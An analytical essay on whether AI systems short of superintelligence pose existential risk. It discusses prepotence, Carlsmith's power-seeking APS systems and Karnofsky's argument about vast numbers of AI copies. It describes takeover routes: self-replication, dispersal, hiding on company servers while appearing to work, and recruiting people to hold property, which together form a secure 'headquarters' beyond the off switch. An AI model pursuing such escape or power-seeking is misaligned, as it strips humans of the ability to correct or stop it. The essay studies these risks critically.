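# Whether AI systems short of superintelligence pose an existential risk, and by which routes

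## What do "highly capable", "superintelligent" and "existential" mean here?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the best-known scenario, a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person, escapes human control and reshapes the world to suit its own goals. Some researchers ask whether less capable systems would be enough. Such systems might match people overall, or beat them at some things and fail at others. The danger would come from the number of systems, the people who direct them, or the economies and armies that have come to depend on them. Whether that fear is reasonable depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and they are hard to define precisely.

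### Superintelligence and general intelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reserves the term for an intellect far above human performance in practically every field people care about. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, repeats this definition but acknowledges that it is vague. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky spelled out how far above human performance a system must be, using a scale for a single domain that runs from subhuman through "par-human" and "weakly superhuman" (better than the best humans most of the time) to "strongly superhuman" and finally optimal. He requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except those where perfect play is possible and nobody could do better, such as noughts and crosses.

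*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier DeepMind paper, requires only that the system outperform every individual human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A machine somewhat better than the best specialist in every field would therefore be a superintelligence by the 2023 definition but not by the 2026 one. So "short of superintelligence" can include very capable systems, and an argument that such systems are dangerous may depend heavily on which definition it uses.

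The line is also harder to draw when a system runs as many copies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances running side by side, so a large enough population of human-level systems might count as one if they worked together well enough. It seems more useful to judge each copy separately, because a million systems that each think about as well as a person pose a different problem from one system that nobody can out-think, even if both could lead to the same outcome.

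Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions vary. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median person, and add that the first system to reach the human median across the full range of tasks will be superhuman at many of them, because current models already are.

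A highly capable system matches or beats skilled people at tasks with serious consequences but is not superintelligent. It may or may not be an AGI.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

Morris and colleagues separate three quantities that people often treat as one when they call an AI system "more advanced". Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Their "Competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of such people, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all of them. Generality is how many kinds of task the system covers. Autonomy is how far it acts on its own, from a tool under full human control to an agent that needs no supervision. Greater ability makes more autonomy feasible, but a company could still build an AGI and decline to let it act alone.

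Their table crudely classes systems as either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five grades of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these grades depend on the number and diversity of the tasks a system masters.

Stockfish, a chess program, shows that a system can rank very high on one of these properties and very low on others. No human can beat it, and Morris and colleagues class it as "Superhuman Narrow AI". But it can only play chess, and only when someone gives it a position, so people do not fear it.

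A frontier model of 2026 (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has a much stranger mix of strengths and weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues list among the year's results a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a run in which OpenAI's systems found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Few people could do either, and probably nobody could do both. Yet models of this family also make mistakes that a beginner would not. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising three chess endgames, each a checkmate in one move. The models produced hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces that users could drag across the board, but the positions they set up were most often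 invalid. In one, it was White's turn to move while Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error.

Mineault and colleagues expect developers to fix that fault, and newer models may well not have it. They argue more broadly that progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce, which makes the next gap hard to predict. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had measured the same unevenness by scoring GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, no points for storing new long-term memories, and 57 out of 100 overall.

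That total is of little use for judging danger. A system with 57 points could be harmless or alarming, depending on which abilities earned them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A weakness in one ability may also block a whole plan. An AI system that cannot remember what happened last week would struggle to run a conspiracy, even if it were excellent at mathematics.

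As of October 2026, no frontier model is a superintelligence by any of the definitions above. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Some researchers have called language models AGI since 2023, using a definition that gives more weight to breadth than to reliability.

### Agents and misaligned goals

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, contrast agents with systems that answer a question and stop. An agent chooses the next step, acts, checks the result and continues without asking for approval each time. They also distinguish how much freedom people give a system from how reliably the system uses it. People may give an unreliable agent broad permissions or closely supervise a very capable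 model. Not every danger requires an agent, since a system with hardly any autonomy could still help a malicious user.

None of this shows what a system will tend to do with its abilities, which Burnell and colleagues treat separately as "propensities". Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) names two ways it can arise. In specification gaming, developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system raises the measure without delivering what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the intended one in new situations. Neither mechanism requires hatred of humanity, consciousness or intelligence above the human level.

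### What makes a catastrophe existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three endpoints, which can overlap. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people live on, possibly in comfort, but have no real influence over the direction of civilisation and no way to regain it. A global catastrophe is very severe worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected.

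A war that killed half of humanity would be by far the worst event in history. But about four billion people would remain, spread over many countries. If they could eventually restore a functioning civilisation, even one without today's institutions, the war would count as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. To call it existential, one would have to show why the survivors could never recover, which takes more evidence than a death toll. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that puts the probability of irrecoverable collapse extremely low. The label has no bearing on how hard people should work to prevent such a war.

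A permanent loss of human control over civilisation would be existential even if nobody died. An example is a prosperous world where nobody is hungry or ill, but automated systems run production, the courts and the government, and people cannot change any important decision by voting or protesting. Most individuals today also have almost no say over the course of civilisation and do not regard this as a disaster, but their societies can still revise laws, replace rulers and abandon bad ideas. People in the prosperous world could not correct a mistake even if all of them recognised it. Relying on machines would not be existential as long as people kept a realistic way to take decisions back.

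Unlike extinction, the second case depends on a value judgement, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, because someone has to decide which forms of influence matter, and whose. If a few hundred people kept all the influence and everyone else had none, humanity as a whole would arguably not have lost control. Grey and Segerie nevertheless count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. That seems right if the regime achieves lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that can no longer be reversed.

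Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is, and asks, among other things, whether to judge one by how the future turns out or by the prospects it leaves at the time. If the survivors of the war had one chance in fifty of rebuilding and succeeded, the war would count as an existential catastrophe judged by prospects but not by outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki take the outcome view, on which a poor chance of recovery is a high risk of irreversible collapse but not yet the collapse itself.

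They also write the distinction between catastrophe and endpoint as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has occurred. To use invented numbers, if the probability of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%, catastrophe adds 0.5 percentage points (10% × 5%) to the total existential risk. If gradual disempowerment without a disaster had a probability of 1%, it would add twice as much. The formula is not a prediction, but it makes two common mistakes easier to see: treating every AI disaster as the end of humanity, and leaving out futures that reach an endpoint without a disaster.

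### The classic argument without its opening premise

The argument that made AI a prominent existential concern, associated above all with Bostrom's book, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals differ from those its makers intended.
3. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, that is, enough superiority over all rivals to take complete control of the world.
4. It uses that control in pursuit of its own goals, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.

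Asking about systems short of superintelligence removes the argument's opening premise. The claim about unintended goals still holds, since misalignment can occur at any level of ability, but the claim about decisive advantage becomes much harder to defend. We can believe that a machine better than every human strategist, scientist and negotiator would find some way to win, even if we can't say how. The same presumption doesn't extend to a machine at the human level, so anyone who thinks it could defeat humanity needs to explain where its advantage would come from.

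Sienicki and Sienicki think limited systems can create serious control problems if people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to important decisions. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, expect most existential concerns to emerge at the "Exceptional" level of AGI and above, and they trace the risks from systems below the "Expert" level mainly to human actions. They made this brief judgement in 2023 without a model to support it, and it doesn't rule out people doing great harm with less capable systems. Some writers replace superintelligence with weaker conditions, such as Critch and Krueger's "prepotent" AI, which transforms the world and which humanity cannot stop, or Carlsmith's "APS" systems, which combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness.

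AI systems short of superintelligence could still lead to an existential outcome by several routes, some of which require neither misaligned goals nor a machine that seizes power. Very many copies of human-level systems might act together and overpower humanity. AI systems, or people who use them, might create weapons that kill on a scale approaching extinction. A small group might take power permanently by using obedient AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler has so far needed. Armed forces might give autonomous systems so much control that a war escalates before anyone can stop it. AI might replace people in the economy, culture and government until humanity loses control without any attack, or many smaller harms might compound until society collapses. Competition between companies and between states might make all of these outcomes more likely, which is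 why Grey and Segerie class it as an amplifier of the other risks.

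## Can an AI system be unstoppable without being more intelligent than people?

A human-level machine could overpower humanity only through an advantage other than better thinking. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of a virus that kills a much larger organism. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense. It only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system, and the host dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

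### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- **Transformation:** it would change humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as significantly as humanity has changed it so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppability:** no group of humans alive at the time could reverse or stop the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should.

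A system is still prepotent if people can redirect the change it causes but cannot stop it. Self-building mining machines spreading across the continents, for example, would be prepotent if people could steer them away from farmland but could not halt them. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch gives a contrasting example, a robot that goes door to door selling very cheap solar panels. It might transform energy supply and geopolitics, but people could stop it by not answering the door.

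The definition of prepotence does not refer to intelligence or goals, and it is not limited to a single machine. The paper defines an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which need not cooperate or come from the same maker. Thousands of competing products could therefore be prepotent together, even if people could easily switch off any one of them.

Critch and Krueger describe prepotence as weaker than human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, but enough to pose a substantial existential risk. Critch's research centre at Berkeley adds, in its announcement *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (CHAI, 2020), that prepotence is more likely to occur before superintelligence.

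"Weaker" is slightly misleading here, because a prepotent system needs fewer mental abilities than a superintelligence but far more success in the world. An AGI on a disconnected computer in a guarded room would not be prepotent. The definition also doesn't determine which would arrive first. If every superintelligence would be unstoppable once deployed, as Bostrom argues, then prepotence can't arrive later than deployed superintelligence, but the first prepotent system might be the first superintelligence. Showing that prepotence would come sooner requires a believable way for a less intelligent system to become unstoppable.

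Critch and Krueger suggest three capabilities that might be enough to make an AI system unstoppable. One is "technological autonomy", the ability to do new science and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Within science and engineering, this is about as demanding as the definition of superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues. The only difference is that the system could be poor at everything else. In the interview, Critch describes a more modest version, a factory that can build more factories, mine its own materials and eventually defend itself.

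Another is replication so fast that the copies use up the Earth's resources before civilisation can intervene. Critch finds this less plausible than the self-expanding factory, though he has no strong position on it. The last is "social acumen", the ability to talk nations into giving up control of their resources. The paper's precedent is the Holocaust, which it attributes in large part to one man's influence through language. The example shows that enormous harm doesn't require a superhuman mind, but it is a poor example of unstoppability because other people eventually stopped him.

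### What makes something hard to stop

Robustness, a system's ability to keep going when people try to stop it, is different from intelligence. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, but anyone running it can close the program. At least five things besides intelligence can make a system robust.

Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to intervene in time. They also cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end the fall, and prices largely recovered within about half an hour. So people can prepare fast, automatic safeguards for fast systems, provided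 they foresee where they will need them.

If an AI system can copy itself, destroying most of the copies may not be enough to stop it. If people destroyed 99% of a million copies, 10,000 would remain, and if those doubled every day there would be more than a million again within a week. Dispersal makes the last copies harder to find. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts an AI system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, which its laboratory notices and shuts down, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Legal control can also be dispersed, as it is with the internet, which has no owner who could lawfully switch it off.

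Human dependence can make a system unstoppable without the system resisting anyone. Critch gives the example of electricity, which he thinks humanity could probably stop using if everyone decided to today, but with great difficulty. He considers this kind of dependence a major way an AI technology could become prepotent. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to work without a scheduling system will protect that system from shutdown, even if the software has no goals.

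Finally, machines can tolerate conditions that people can't. Critch and Krueger note that engineers already design machines for the deep ocean, space and Mars. Carlsmith adds that a biological weapon would not harm an AI system, and that one without a known location might not fear retaliation. This advantage is limited, though, because machines need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people currently run the industries that supply them. Carlsmith also notes that the world's infrastructure is built around human use.

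### Four test cases

Each of the following has some of these properties, though none is an advanced AI system. The verdicts are based on Critch and Krueger's two conditions.

| Case | Transformative? | Unstoppable? | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying computer worm | No | People can contain it, but may never remove the last copy | None beyond fixed instructions |
| Invasive species | Yes, but usually in one region | Often on a continent; much less so on a small island | At most that of an animal |
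| Microbes that oxygenated the atmosphere | Yes, across the planet | Nobody was there to try | None |
| Global market | Yes | No, if everyone agreed to stop it | No mind of its own, but it draws on many human minds |

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Copies survived for years on machines that nobody had updated, even though the program had no understanding of the people trying to stop it. But most people barely noticed the worm, and its effects fell far short of transforming the Earth.

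Cane toads have changed much more. People brought them to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and they have since spread across northern Australia, where they poison many of the native predators that eat them. Nobody has found a way to remove the toads from the mainland. Conservationists have, however, cleared rats from whole islands, including South Georgia. Rats are as intelligent on islands as on continents, so the difference has to do with territory and cost. But Australians can contain some of the damage from the toads, and an invasive species in one part of the world falls far short of the transformation condition.

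The microbes are the closest match. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria released oxygen as waste, and it gradually accumulated in the atmosphere. Oxygen was toxic to many of the organisms then alive. The bacteria had no plan, no brain and no interest in their competitors, yet they changed the chemistry of the whole planet. But they had an enormous length of time and no opponent who could understand what was happening, so their example doesn't show that mindless organisms could do the same in a few decades against eight billion people.

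A global market transforms the Earth faster, and nobody directs it. But it fails the unstoppability condition by definition, because trade would stop if everyone agreed to stop trading tomorrow, however terrible the consequences. Governments have also ended particular trades. Critch and Krueger mention CFCs, chemicals that scientists found in 1973 to be damaging the ozone layer and that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out. The response to greenhouse gases is less encouraging. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and that the problem was still growing when he wrote.

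Climate change shows how demanding Critch's definition of "unstoppable" is. He says that people would succeed in stopping it if every human agreed to, so it doesn't qualify. But eight billion people never agree unanimously. If people could stop a process together, but anyone who stopped alone would lose out, it might end the same way as an unstoppable one. Critch and Krueger describe AI that leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point, but they leave this case out of their main analysis. I think that excludes one of the more realistic dangers, especially since they list unsafe races between developers among the conditions that raise the risk.

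The four cases show that something can be transformative or robust without being intelligent. But none of them involves something that both transforms the world rapidly and survives a determined worldwide effort to stop it.

### Why an unstoppable change might be deadly

Being unstoppable is not the same as being lethal. Critch and Krueger connect the two with what they call the Human Fragility Argument, which runs roughly as follows:

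1. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions, including oxygen, liquid water, temperature, air pressure, radiation, digestible food and the absence of many poisons.
2. Machines can operate across a much wider range, so a system of machines could continue to function after the Earth had left the human range.
3. A prepotent AI system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale in a way that people could not stop.
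4. Many possible changes, if they continued to accumulate, would eventually violate at least one of the conditions for human survival.
5. Therefore, a prepotent system that nobody had made an effort to render safe would probably make the Earth unsurvivable for humans.

They add that a coordinated safety effort would lower the risk, but that nobody can say by how much without a rigorous theory. Critch compares the levels of chemical elements on Earth to knobs, and argues that turning almost any of them up far enough would kill people. People can correct a mistake gradually only while they control the knobs.

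The premises about human biology are hard to dispute, but the step from "many changes would kill us" to "this change probably would" is much weaker. Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but rely on there being many. Their conclusion therefore depends on how likely each condition for survival is to be violated, and the argument gives no reason to prefer a high probability to a low one. With twenty independent conditions, a 5% chance of violating each would give about a 64% chance that at least one failed, while a 0.1% chance would give about 2%.

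The paper also compares an arbitrary prepotent system to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But nobody would pick an AI system at random from all the physically possible ones. Companies and governments would build it for some purpose, probably with living customers or citizens in mind. The paper partly accepts this, since it says the odds depend on how much effort people put into constraining development.

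Humanity is an awkward precedent for the argument, because people have transformed the Earth as much as the definition requires and are far more numerous now than when they started. One reason is that farmers and factory owners breathe the same air as everyone else, so they have some incentive to clean it up if their pollution makes it dangerous. Machines that ran their own mines and power stations would have no such incentive unless somebody gave them one. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies only to systems that no longer need living people to maintain them.

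The definition also doesn't establish the conclusion, because people who can't stop a change may still be able to direct it, as Critch and Krueger themselves say, and a change that people can steer need not make the world unsurvivable. For example, a system might unstoppably expand hospitals and schools. Critch allows that such a system is conceivable but thinks that almost every prepotent system people could make would be unsurvivable, so he concludes that nobody should make one. He also says that he may be confused and that making such a system safe may be easy. His advice seems sensible even if his estimate is wrong, because people would be giving up the ability to correct the system before they knew whether it needed correcting.

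The paper uses "misaligned prepotent AI" to mean any prepotent system that humanity could not survive. This is narrower than the usual meaning of misalignment, which concerns unintended goals. Critch later said he would have preferred the term "unsurvivable", which is clearer.

### Carlsmith's alternative

Carlsmith also wanted a condition less demanding than superintelligence, but he approached it from the opposite direction. Prepotence describes what a system does to the world. His "APS" systems have three properties that might allow them to do it:

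- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** the model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

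AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead but isn't an APS system, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. A system that was better than any human at hacking but bad at poetry and child care could qualify, as long as it also planned with an understanding of power. Many smaller systems can count as one APS system if together they do what such a system does.

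These conditions are deliberately loose. Carlsmith says they cover some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. An APS system is therefore one whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. Whether those attempts would succeed is a separate step in his argument, which he treats as difficult. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible and affordable by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that misaligned ones would cause an existential catastrophe by then. In May 2022 he raised the second figure to more than 10%. He emphasises that these estimates are subjective.

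Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because an AI system that seeks to keep its power would try to stop people from correcting it. This also counts against some of Critch and Krueger's examples. Radioactive contamination, for instance, spreads and is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't resist cleanup. If a system doesn't seek power, he argues, the harm it can do is limited by the power it already has, and it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination, but they too lack the relevant kind of intelligence.

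This reasoning works well for a malfunctioning factory but less well for a system people depend on, because they may notice the problem and still decline to switch the system off. "The power it already has" could also be considerable if a government has handed over its electricity supply, communications and food distribution. APS leaves this danger out unless the system also plans and understands power, while prepotence covers it only once the change has become impossible to stop.

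The definition of prepotence doesn't specify how a system becomes unstoppable, so an engineer can't test for it as one could test for hacking skill. It also excludes a dictator's perfectly obedient AI army. If the dictator could order the army to stand down, at least one human could stop it, so it is not prepotent even if everyone else is helpless against it. Critch and Krueger restrict their paper to extinction and set aside weapons that people develop with AI's help. Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment without extinction, but only by AI systems that have escaped human control. Several of the main routes to disaster therefore fall outside both concepts.

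### Would people not find a countermeasure?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still reply that people adapt. Programmers write patches to stop worms, and scientists develop vaccines against new pathogens. On this view, people would eventually defeat a system that relied on a fixed trick. To remain unstoppable, it would have to keep inventing new tricks before people could respond, which would mean out-thinking them.

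Much of the literature implicitly assumes that an unstoppable AI system would have to be superintelligent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects the idea that people could simply turn off a dangerous superintelligence, because it would anticipate the attempt and prepare countermeasures. That is a fair answer about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that less capable systems would be hard to turn off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control and finds that it requires competence but not intent, yet it still takes a superintelligent AI as the source of the hazard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that AGI poses significant risks but focuses on misaligned superintelligence as the irreversible threat.

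Carlsmith gives further reasons for optimism. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to the best organisations, especially if they have trustworthy AI of their own. Developing technology takes laboratories, materials and experiments, which are hard to hide. People also respond to accidents, as when several countries cut back on nuclear power after a few of them, arguably by too much.

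Still, the sceptic's claim is too strong, because something can survive intelligent opposition without being more intelligent than its opponents. Bacteria cannot think, but they evolve resistance to antibiotics that chemists spent years developing. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but every attempt to get rid of the common cold has failed. A large population that varies and copies itself can keep evolving new defences without understanding them. That doesn't mean such a population could also transform the planet, and the common cold has not done so.

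Dependence is the more serious problem for the sceptic. People might know how to stop a system and succeed in doing so, but cause a famine. Strictly speaking, the system would become prepotent only when people were unable to stop it, not just unwilling. But people lose skills they don't use. If AI systems ran agriculture for two generations, people might be unable to feed themselves without them, and a collective decision to shut the systems down might come too late to save anyone.

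I would not expect a simple self-copying machine to defeat humanity if it appeared suddenly and faced competent, united defenders, so the objection succeeds in that case. It is much less convincing where people have adopted the system and dismantled the alternatives.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

The definition of prepotence is also hard to apply, because it depends on what would happen if every human tried to stop a system. Nobody can test this in advance, and if people tried to stop a system and failed, they would learn that it was prepotent too late to use the knowledge. A government could hardly write a law against deploying prepotent systems if it had no way to identify them beforehand.

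Critch and Krueger list "unrecognised prepotence" as a risk in its own right and say that avoiding it would take a rigorous scientific theory. Developers might release a prepotent system because they had assessed it badly or because it had learned to hide its abilities. They might also release a harmless system that became prepotent later. For example, Group A could run an AI system that lacked one crucial ability, and Group B could publish an algorithm that supplied it. Neither group would have built a prepotent system, and each product might have passed a safety test on its own.

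People routinely judge dangers they can't test in full by measuring simpler things that would have to be true first. For an unstoppable AI system, these include whether it can copy itself to computers outside its owner's control, whether it can pay for those computers, and whether a city's water supply could operate without it, and for how long. The essay *The Problem* quotes one attempt of this kind from Anthropic, which associated its fourth AI safety level with models clearly able to replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. It is still hard to test whether a model could do this indefinitely, but evaluators can at least test replication and the acquisition of resources separately, in a controlled environment.

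A country could test its dependence on automated systems by rehearsing a shutdown, for example by switching off its automated logistics for a weekend to see whether anyone still knew how to deliver food without them. Success would be good evidence that people could stop the system at that time, but not that they could do so ten years later, because prepotence depends on human strength as well as the machine's. Critch and Krueger point out that a conflict that destroyed human resources or coordination could make an existing system unsurvivable even if the system itself did not change.

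## Could systems no smarter than people defeat humanity by force of numbers?

AI systems no smarter than people might still defeat humanity by force of numbers, because their owners could run a great many copies of them. The best-known version of this argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to. He supposes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether the attempt could succeed.

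### The argument and the sum behind it

Karnofsky reasons roughly as follows:

1. Around 2036, someone trains an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training the system takes far more computation than running it.
3. Whoever trained it can therefore use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
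4. The copies earn money, which pays for more computers, and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run, until there are perhaps billions of them.
5. A population of that size, with human skills and its own resources, could overpower humanity if its members worked together to do so.

The figures behind the third step come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. The sum itself is short:

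copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training a system takes 10^30 operations and running it takes 10^14 a second, so the computation used for training could instead run one copy for 10^16 seconds. That is enough to run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million in a footnote. This is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion, and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. If every copy ran around the clock, together they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs.

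The sum measures computation, not the number of computers. If the training had taken four months, the same machines could run about 950 million copies at once.

The result depends heavily on both inputs, as the table shows. The training figure in the last two rows roughly matches the largest training runs of 2025. The figure of 10^13 for the computation needed to run a model is an assumption. It would fit a model that uses 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) at 50 tokens a second.

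| Operations for training | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |

Karnofsky assumes that running a system takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. The second row uses her figure instead. He says that using all of her central assumptions, which put human-level AI later, would give an even larger population than his.

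A reader who commented on Karnofsky's essay checked the claim differently. He wrote that, as a rule of thumb, the money spent training a language model would pay for it to generate about as much text as it was trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could then produce another 20 trillion, enough to run only about 13,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second. The reader still found the argument largely convincing, but he expected the ratio to level off as developers ran out of text, unless models began to learn from data they generated themselves. Developers have since moved some way in that direction by training models on the models' own attempts at problems.

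Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a figure closer to the third row in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the computers used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million instances at 25 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people, the population of the country of geniuses to which he compares such a system. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But he defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so his conclusion doesn't carry over to systems that merely match people.

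These estimates put the number of copies somewhere between the population of a large town and that of a large country. The lower figures don't refute Karnofsky, because his fourth step allows the population to grow. But they mean the copies might spend a long time as a small minority that depends on its owners for electricity.

### What numbers can and cannot do

Karnofsky says that few things on Earth could end civilisation if they "tried", and that anyone who builds one should have to explain why it would be safe. But the world's farmers could starve everyone else by refusing to sell food, and its soldiers could defeat the rest of the population. People don't treat either group as an existential risk, because its members have no common plan to attack everyone else. Groups that could win if they coordinated perfectly are fairly common, and most of the danger depends on whether they would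 coordinate.

History also suggests that numbers matter less than position. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later, largely because tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought on his side. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed. The main exception is Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people outnumbered everyone else by roughly eight to one, and even that war lasted from 1791 to 1804.

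The copies would also have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could recruit people and operate robots and weapons remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and says we would be right to worry about those humans. That worry would be justified, but the comparison is imperfect because people might be able to shut down the computers running the copies.

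AI systems that defeated humanity might also struggle to keep themselves running afterwards. One commenter argued that systems that destroyed civilisation would destroy their own power stations, and that replacing human labour might take about a million robots with human physical abilities. Another answered that the systems could use existing chips and salvaged parts for decades while they built up an industry. Both could be right, depending on the systems' goals. A reckless system might not care whether it survived, but one that planned to use the world afterwards would need the robots first, and people would probably notice them being built.

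### Getting beyond the off switch

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the few places that house most of the servers if they recognised the threat in time. In his account, the AI systems therefore need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can run without interference. He describes several ways they might get one:

- They might persuade, pay or threaten people to hold the property for them, so that it officially belonged to humans.
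- They might keep running on a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work.
- They might strike a deal with a government, or already operate enough military equipment to defend some territory.

From there they could earn money, expand and acquire enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack some small countries today. Karnofsky thinks the scale of the threat could remain unclear for a long time.

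He adds that a huge population might fit into a small space, perhaps underground. His own figures make this hard to believe. A leading chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10^15 operations a second and uses roughly a kilowatt, so 317 million copies at 10^14 operations a second each would need about 32 gigawatts, the output of some thirty large nuclear reactors. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, the electricity supplier would notice the demand. A million copies at 10^13 operations a second each would be easier to hide, since they would need only about 10 megawatts, as much as an ordinary data centre. But that population is much smaller than the one that makes the argument frightening.

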